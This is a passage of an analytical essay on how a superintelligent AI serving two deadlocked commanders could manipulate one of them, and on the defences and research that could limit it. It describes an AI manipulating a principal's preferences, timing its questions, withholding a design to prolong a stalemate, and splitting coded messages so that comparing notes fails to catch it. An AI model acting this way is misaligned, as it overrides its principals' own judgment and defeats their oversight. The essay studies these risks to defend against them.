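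This is a reasonable defence of what those mediators did, but it doesn't cover what the servant did to Ben. Diplomatic manipulators mostly change what the parties stand to gain or lose. The settlers knew that Kissinger was offering them money and could decide whether it was enough. These methods aren't fully open either, since Zartman and Touval say that such payments shouldn't look like buying agreement, even though they do buy it. But they still let people judge the offer by their own standards, which a year of carefully timed evenings doesn't.

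If a deadlock threatened lives, Ada and Ben could let the servant offer inducements openly, on terms they had agreed in advance. They should also watch for signs that the servant, as their diplomat, is prolonging a stalemate for its own benefit. It could, for example, hold back a cheaper launch system it had already designed until both commanders were tired enough to accept something else.

### Joint sessions and a shared record

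Mediators often meet each side separately. People speak more freely in private, and a mediator who knows both sides' real priorities can find trades they would miss. But each side then learns only what the mediator chooses to tell it about the other. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) quotes a description of the mediator's job as "communicating selected information back and forth". The servant may get agreement by choosing what to pass on. Kydd's neutral mediator, who had good reason to exaggerate the challenger's resolve, also spoke to the holder alone.

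The commanders could require the servant to discuss the dispute only when both are present, and to keep a complete record that both can read and it can't edit. This would stop it from telling only Ada about a launch failure and only Ben about ore on Mars, or bringing up the budget on nights when Ben is lonely. A joint session serves the same purpose as the pooled-information check, but in advance, because both commanders hear the same information.

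The rule would not cover facts that the servant hides from both commanders, or conversations that aren't officially about the dispute. For example, the servant could talk to Ben about his childhood love of the stars without mentioning a budget. To prevent that, the commanders would have to record all its conversations with either of them, which would be a serious loss of privacy for people who may also use it as a doctor or a friend.

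Joint sessions also make the commanders less candid. Ben may not want to admit in front of Ada that he cares far more about the ocean than about space, and without that admission nobody finds the trade. The commanders could get around this by each sending the servant confidential notes about their priorities, while requiring it to reply to both of them at once. The Habermas Machine worked somewhat like this, since participants wrote their opinions in private and all saw the same leading statements. Ben should still assume that Ada could work out some of what he wrote from the servant's replies.

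This doesn't conflict with the House of Lords' insistence that the wife be seen alone. Privacy protected her because it kept out the person who might be influencing her. For Ben, that influence would come mainly from the servant, so he should meet his adviser privately and have someone else present when he meets the servant.

### When more conversation helps the persuader

With more than two commanders, extra conversation among them doesn't always make the servant's job harder, as Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025) show in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*. In their model, a sender needs a certain number of people to approve something, and each person sees the message sent to them and those sent to the people they are in touch with.

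Their formulas give the results for a small case. Suppose Ada and Ben share command with Cara and Dev, and the servant may act if any three of them approve. A plan has a 30% chance of being good. Each commander approves if the servant's message makes the plan at least 50% likely to be good. The servant wants approval either way and follows a scheme that all four know:

- If the plan is good, it privately tells all four to approve.
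- If the plan is bad, then four times in seven it tells three of them, chosen at random, to approve and the other one to reject.
- In the remaining bad cases, it tells all four to reject.

A commander who receives "approve" can work out that the plan is exactly 50% likely to be good, and approves it. The plan passes 70% of the time.

Now suppose Ada and Ben compare messages, and so do Cara and Dev. If the servant tells Ada to reject a bad plan, Ben finds out and rejects it too. That leaves two approvals, which isn't enough. The servant has to win over both pairs together, and the best it can do is 60%.

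Next, suppose the four sit in a circle and each compares messages with both neighbours. Ada sees Ben's and Dev's messages but not those of Cara, who sits opposite. Everyone now sees three of the four messages, yet the servant can get back to 70%. For example, it can split each recommendation into three coded pieces that can be read only when all three are combined. It puts one piece of Ada's recommendation in her own message, one in Ben's and one in Dev's. Ada sees all three pieces and each of the others sees only two, so only she can read her recommendation. The servant does the same for everyone, which restores the private messages it had at the start. This wouldn't work in the pairs, because Ada and Ben saw exactly the same messages.

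| Who compares messages | Messages each commander sees | All plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 of 4 | 70% | 57% |
| Two pairs | 2 of 4 | 60% | 43% |
| Neighbours in a circle | 3 of 4 | 70% | 57% |
| Everybody | 4 of 4 | 60% | 43% |

The differences can be larger. In Kerman and colleagues' own example, a company needs five of nine customers to adopt its software. It succeeds 93% of the time if the customers don't talk to each other, 89% if eight of them talk in pairs, 93% if they talk in a circle, and 67% if everyone shares everything.

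Real commanders who received fragments of code would presumably ask to see the rest, so the example is more a warning about partial sharing than a forecast of what a servant would do. Giving everyone the whole record solves the problem. In this model, so does requiring all the commanders to approve, because the servant then succeeds 60% of the time however much they share. The problem therefore can't affect Ada and Ben while each keeps a veto, but it could affect a council that decides by majority.

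### A separate AI adviser for each commander

Human advisers may be too slow to read everything a superintelligence produces, so Ada and Ben might each want an AI system to represent them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views and joins online deliberations while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks proposed group statements and may propose one itself. The site then combines the rankings to choose the winning statement.

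When Low and colleagues wrote, the site had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents. They measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from their notes alone, and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

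Low and colleagues suggest that the model may be expressing its own views in place of the user's. The evidence is modest, since only 33 opinions came after an interview on the topic, and opinions can be similar and still faithful. But it points to a danger for Ada and Ben. If both their advisers drift towards the same moderate view, the advisers may settle on a figure that neither commander would have chosen, even without manipulation by the servant. Each adviser should therefore interview its commander afresh about every dispute and never sign on the commander's behalf.

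An adviser that isn't a copy of the servant may be much weaker than it, but could still help Ben. Even if the adviser would lose an argument about rocket engineering, it could point out that none of his recorded reasons has changed, that he spent two hundred evenings with the servant, and that nobody has checked the servant's main claim. A person or a modest AI system could do that, though the servant might still persuade Ben to ignore the adviser, or persuade the adviser too.

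Copies are more dangerous because they can look like a second opinion. A copy of the servant would share its blind spots, and if the servant favoured agreement, the copy probably would too. Buying the adviser from another company may not solve this. On Habermolt, some users connected agents from outside the site, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike as those of the site's own agents, with a similarity score of 0.747. A human adviser working alongside the AI one would probably add more independence than a second model.

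Before relying on an adviser, the commanders could test whether it objects to invented agreements, including a few that are plainly bad for Ben by his own record. However, loyal advisers may object to everything and leave Ada and Ben deadlocked for longer.

### Waiting, voting again and keeping decisions reversible

The simplest protection is time away from the servant. After Ada and Ben agree, neither would have contact with it for a fixed period. Each would then vote again, separately and in secret, without having to give a reason. The agreement would lapse unless both confirmed it. Requiring a second yes is better than only allowing objections, because someone with vague doubts may not bother to object.

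This would catch agreements that depended on fatigue, a passing mood or daily reinforcement. But the wait may need to be long. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months. That effect came from a single conversation, and Ben had a year of conversations, so more of his change might last.

A year's wait confirms nothing if Ben still talks to the servant every morning. The court counted Miss Allcard's six years of silence against her, but she had left the sisterhood before those years began. Even a break in contact might not be enough, because the servant could prepare Ben for it beforehand, or reach him through Ada if she kept talking to it.

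The effects of honest persuasion also fade, so if Ben drifts back towards 20, he may have forgotten the flight records rather than escaped manipulation. Before the second vote, his adviser should show him the reasons he recorded at the start and the reasons he later gave for changing his mind. If he still wants 80, the change may be genuine, or the effects of manipulation may not have worn off.

Ada and Ben could avoid deadlock while they wait by agreeing in advance to spend 50 units a year on settlement until the second vote. The bigger drawback of waiting is losing the servant's help with everything else. They could keep some of that help by letting other people pass it written requests on unrelated matters, though the servant might slip a message into its replies. They would also need an exception for emergencies, and someone other than the servant should decide what counts as one.

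Finally, the commanders can make decisions easy to reverse. On Habermolt, users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has contributed, and the site then recalculates the result. Because people forget to check, it also sends each user a weekly email about a recent action by their agent that may have misrepresented them. Ada and Ben could have the settlement budget return to 50 every year unless both renewed it after a break from the servant. This would help if Ben had second thoughts or the colony turned out badly, but not if Ben had come to love the colony, because he would gladly renew its budget each year.

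Reversibility can also undermine good agreements. Suppose Ada gives up the ocean in return for 70 units on settlement. If Ben could keep the ocean and cancel the 70 units, she would be foolish to make the trade, so cancelling one half should cancel the other. Similarly, English courts usually undo a transaction when they find undue influence. But some decisions are irreversible, such as sending settlers on ships that can't return. The commanders should wait longest before making those, and launch nothing until people who don't depend on the servant have checked why each commander agreed.

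## Building a servant with no motive to change its commanders

Advisers, joint sessions and waiting periods are ways to contain a servant that gains something when Ben changes his mind. Its builders could instead try to remove the gain. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for a single user. A deadlock between two commanders is a hard test for all of them.

### How a servant can choose what it learns

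Nobody can write down in advance everything that Ada and Ben want, so a practical servant would have to learn its goal from them while it works. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied what can go wrong when an AI learns its goal while pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier, so a child who aims to be a banker can expect 10 points, while a child who aims to be a doctor can expect only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can expect more points by asking the mother.

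Ada and Ben's servant could do the same by choosing when to ask. Suppose Ben says he wants 20 units in the morning but 80 on a lonely evening, and the servant treats his first answer as final. Ada wants 80, so the servant can score 200 by asking Ben in the evening but at most 140 by asking in the morning. It therefore asks in the evening, and the log records only that it asked Ben what he wanted.

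Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Let *h* be a complete history of what the AI did and observed, and let π be its policy. Each history leads the AI to some goal, or to a mixture of goals if it is still unsure. The expected goal under a policy is then

Σ *P*(*h* | π) × (the goal learned from *h*), summed over all complete histories.

The process is unriggable if, from any point the AI has reached, this sum is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not alter. If Ben has a settled wish and reports it truthfully whenever anyone asks, the servant can learn what he wants but can't change it.

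An unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the AI can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal is still 50% likely, so the process is unriggable, but the AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, before important news arrives, a servant could shape how Ben will react to it without changing the odds of what he ends up wanting.

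A worse problem with riggable processes arises if asking the mother takes 1 point from the child whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking is the worse choice under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to guaranteed losses of this kind under some relabelling of its possible goals, and that an unriggable process never does.

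An AI may also avoid learning what its commanders want. In one simulation, an agent could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Both parents would have told it to be a doctor, but it treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked. It therefore went straight for the money without asking and credited itself with 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. If Ada and Ben's servant expected Ben to say he no longer wanted 80 units, it would have a similar reason not to ask him. The commanders should therefore set the dates of any second vote themselves.

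### Asking what Ben would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the AI can't affect, which they illustrate with an envelope. An AI that must pursue the goal somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal, but one that must pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. The builders can also tell the AI to pursue what somebody would have written by then if nobody had turned it on. Forging a note would then be useless, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

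For Ben, the first envelope is the record he made before the dispute, and the last is what he would have wanted if the servant had never spoken to him. Both still have the weaknesses they had as baselines, such as holding Ben to a mistake. But using either as the goal stops the servant from gaining anything by making Ben easier to satisfy. Every budget from 20 to 80 is worth a total of 140 points when judged by his original wishes.

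The servant still needs Ben's signature under the unanimity rule. Deadlock is worth 0, so a servant that judges everything by Ben's original wishes gains 140 points a year by changing him until he signs. The counterfactual goal doesn't remove this incentive, because the servant's permission to act still depends on Ben's present wishes.

Armstrong and colleagues also admit that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the AI is running, so a lot has to be settled rigorously in advance. This is awkward for Ada and Ben, because anyone who commands a superintelligence will want to be able to correct its goal later, and each way of correcting it gives the servant something to influence.

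### Removing the gain that runs through Ben's mind

A later method can also deal with the signature. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Their leading example is people's preferences. There may be no defensible way to rank people's political views, for instance, and even if there is, builders may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to remove any incentive to control the delicate part, without saying what it should be.

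The method starts from a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. For Ada and Ben, one route runs from the servant's conversation to Ben's wishes, then to his signature, and then to the servant's score. By an earlier theorem, the servant in this kind of diagram can have an incentive to control Ben's wishes exactly when some route runs from its action through those wishes to its score. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the score by other routes. To score an action, the builders estimate how Ben's wishes would have developed after some default action, then use that estimate to work out everything else, including whether he signs.

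Farquhar and colleagues note that some earlier proposals assumed the protected part of the world could not directly affect the rest. That assumption fails here because Ben's wishes determine how he votes.

The next table compares three objectives over ten years. Its figures do not come from the paper, and it assumes that Ada and Ben refuse every compromise. The servant can change what Ben wants in one year, or spend four years designing a launch system that gives Ada her colony for 20 units.

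| Plan | Judged by wishes at the time | Judged by Ben's original wishes, but he votes as he now wishes | Path-specific: Ben's original wishes decide both his score and his vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the deadlock alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change Ben, then spend 80 | 1,800 | 1,260 | 0 |
| Design the launch system, then spend 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Only the path-specific objective favours the launch system. Under that objective, the servant gains nothing from spending a year on Ben, because it must plan as if he would still refuse 80 units.

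The result depends on what the builders protect. Ada asked for 80 units because she believed a colony needed that many. If the builders protect that belief as well as her wish for a colony, the servant must plan as if she would never accept 20, and the launch system becomes worthless too.

### Influence without a motive

A servant with no incentive to change Ben may still change him by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world stable if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. Their method is safe only when the delicate part is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many competing influences. Ben may hear from one adviser far more than from anyone else, so his views are probably less stable than a typical voter's.

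The researchers tested the method on a simulated recommender system in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users topics they already liked. The researchers also say that stability is hard to prove.

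In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent takes the long way round, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it uses the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we would want, and it seems fine for a footpath, but it is less comfortable in Ben's case. If an innocent conversation about the stars left him wanting 80 units, the servant would willingly collect his signature the next morning. It would not have engineered his consent, because it never aimed to change what he wanted, but his original objection would still be gone.

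Builders also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences fixed. Experiments can determine the effects the method needs only over a single step, so beyond that the builders must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. In Ben's case, they need a model of him that the servant didn't supply.

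One attractive default is an honest adviser who would have told Ben the ships' true failure rate. The servant would then plan as if Ben knew that rate. But it would have no incentive to tell him, so it might make excellent plans that assume he knows the rate when he doesn't. The builders would have to add a separate requirement that it correct him.

### Three ways to limit influence directly

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI that can change its user. Five score the AI by different versions of the person's preferences: those held at the time, at the end, or at the start, those that would have developed without the AI, or some version that the builders consider correct. Of the other three, one uses a short planning horizon, one bans influence, and one requires every version of the person to approve.

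A servant that looks only one step ahead would not spend a year changing what Ben wants, but it would still gain from anything that got his signature today. A short horizon therefore restrains a weak persuader more than a strong one, and a superintelligence may need only one conversation. Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often unclear whether a system is as short-sighted as its builders intended.

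**A ban on influence** is an objective that forbids the AI to change how people's preferences would naturally evolve. Because a person's cognitive state includes beliefs in this model, the ban, read strictly, would stop the servant from telling Ben the failure rate or telling Ada that a cheaper launch system exists. The servant would be safe to leave alone with the commanders, but it could do almost nothing about their deadlock.

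Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, since teaching assistants and therapy chatbots are meant to influence people. Their last objective allows a policy only if no version of the person would prefer inaction, a test called unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

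This standard is sensible for a single user who loses little if the AI stays idle, but it is very weak under deadlock. The next table applies it to Ada and Ben over ten years. The calculation is not from Carroll and colleagues, whose model has only one person.

| Plan | Ada | Original Ben | Changed Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain deadlocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split evenly from the first year | 700 | 700 | 700 |
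| Change Ben for a year, then spend 80 | 900 | 360 | 900 |

The original Ben gets only 40 points a year from a budget of 80, but he would get nothing from inaction, so the engineered consent meets the first requirement. The second requirement doesn't exclude it either, because Ada and the changed Ben both prefer it to the even split.

The commanders could strengthen the test by agreeing in advance on a budget for any year when they disagree, so that they get something even if the servant does nothing. If that budget gives settlement 50 units, the original Ben has 70 points a year without the servant's help, and the manipulation fails the test. Any standing budget that gives settlement less than 80 units would have the same effect, because he would get more than 40 points.

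But the stronger test also blocks good plans. Suppose the standing budget is 50. The launch system gives Ada and the original Ben 100 points each, but the changed Ben, who wants 80 units spent for their own sake, would give its budget of 20 only 40 points, so he vetoes it. The test gives a veto to every version of Ben that the servant could produce, even if that version never exists. A more persuasive servant could produce more versions, and eventually one would prefer the standing budget to every alternative, so only inaction would pass.

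Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are still somewhat hopeful, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

They also acknowledge that their model lets people score what happens to them but not, directly, how their preferences changed, and they suggest adding this. It would help with Ben, since the manipulation and the honest correction differ mainly in how they changed what he wanted. He could contribute his private notes on which kinds of persuasion he objects to, but that would give the servant the list he was better off keeping from it.

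### What a silent servant costs

Suppose the builders cautiously forbid the servant to influence either commander. Ben then never learns the failure rate that would move him from 20 to 60, and if the commanders split the difference, they settle on 50 instead of 70.

| Budget | Ada | Ben, by what he would want if he knew the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50, after silence | 70 | 90 |
| 70, after correction | 90 | 90 |

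By this measure Ben does equally well either way, but Ada loses 20 points a year if the servant stays silent. The servant could have prevented this loss with one page of flight records. A judge who treated silence as neutral would miss that the servant had put Ben's mistake ahead of Ada's wishes. If the mistake kept the dispute deadlocked, both would lose.

A total ban on influence therefore seems to give up too much. A better design might follow Farquhar and colleagues, who divide the world into parts that are easy to reward and parts that are best left alone. The failure rate of the ships has a right answer that other people can check, but how much Ben ought to care about Earth does not. Builders could reward the servant for how accurately the commanders answer a set list of factual questions, and use a path-specific objective so that it earns no reward through changes to their values.

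The commanders should write the list themselves, before the dispute if possible, so that the servant can't choose which mistakes to correct. It would then have a reason to correct Ada's mistakes as well as Ben's, even when the truth would widen their disagreement.

This is only a sketch, and the line between facts and values is often blurred. Whether a species confined to one planet is fragile is partly a factual question, but a servant that taught Ben the answer would probably also change what he cares about. It could still choose which stories to use in teaching him. Training may also fail to produce a servant that pursues the objective its builders wrote. Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest this risk, because their models learned to follow their grader.

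### What developers' written rules can add

Companies that build AI models also publish rules for how the models should behave, and use them in training. These rules can cover conduct that no one knows how to express as a formula. They apply to today's assistants, but the builders of a future servant might well start from something similar.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a version of the company's rules organised around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A year of carefully timed evenings with Ben would plainly go against that, whatever he signed at the end.

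The same rules contain a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Rank can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but not one between Ada and Ben, who have the same rank. Once both want 80 units, their orders no longer conflict, so a rule for resolving conflicts doesn't apply.

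A new part of the rules explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. This helps most users. In Ben's case, a year of conversations would contain plenty of evidence that he wants 80 units, but the servant's own influence would have produced much of it.

In *Our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. A servant built this way couldn't justify changing what Ben wants on the grounds that the deadlock was bad for the world. But it could still have a motive to change him if he and Ada told it to "settle this between us", because it is supposed to obey them.

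Microsoft AI's 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The company intends it to guide models from 2027, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described it as a constitution of sorts for them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

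That principle suits the deadlock well. Changing what Ben wants in order to get past his veto is arguably a way of working around the unanimity rule, and a servant that accepted failure wouldn't try it. But a servant that had learned to describe its influence as helping Ben to grow might not recognise it as a workaround.

Good examples could help, but they are hard to write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's rules because more than one reason already settles the answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Telling Ben the true failure rate and exploiting his loneliness are easy cases. In a more useful example, Ben would ask the servant to argue for space settlement and it would argue honestly, but his agreement would also free it to act.

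A rule could require a shared servant to treat its commanders' order as provisional whenever they agree after it has discussed their dispute with them. The servant would disclose what it had told each commander and wait for people who don't depend on it to confirm the agreement. To keep this workable, the commanders could limit the rule to large decisions and to agreements that already need an explanation under their fixed rule.

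The servant might not follow the rule. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match that description. The commanders should therefore arrange the confirmation themselves and make sure the servant can't carry out the order without it.
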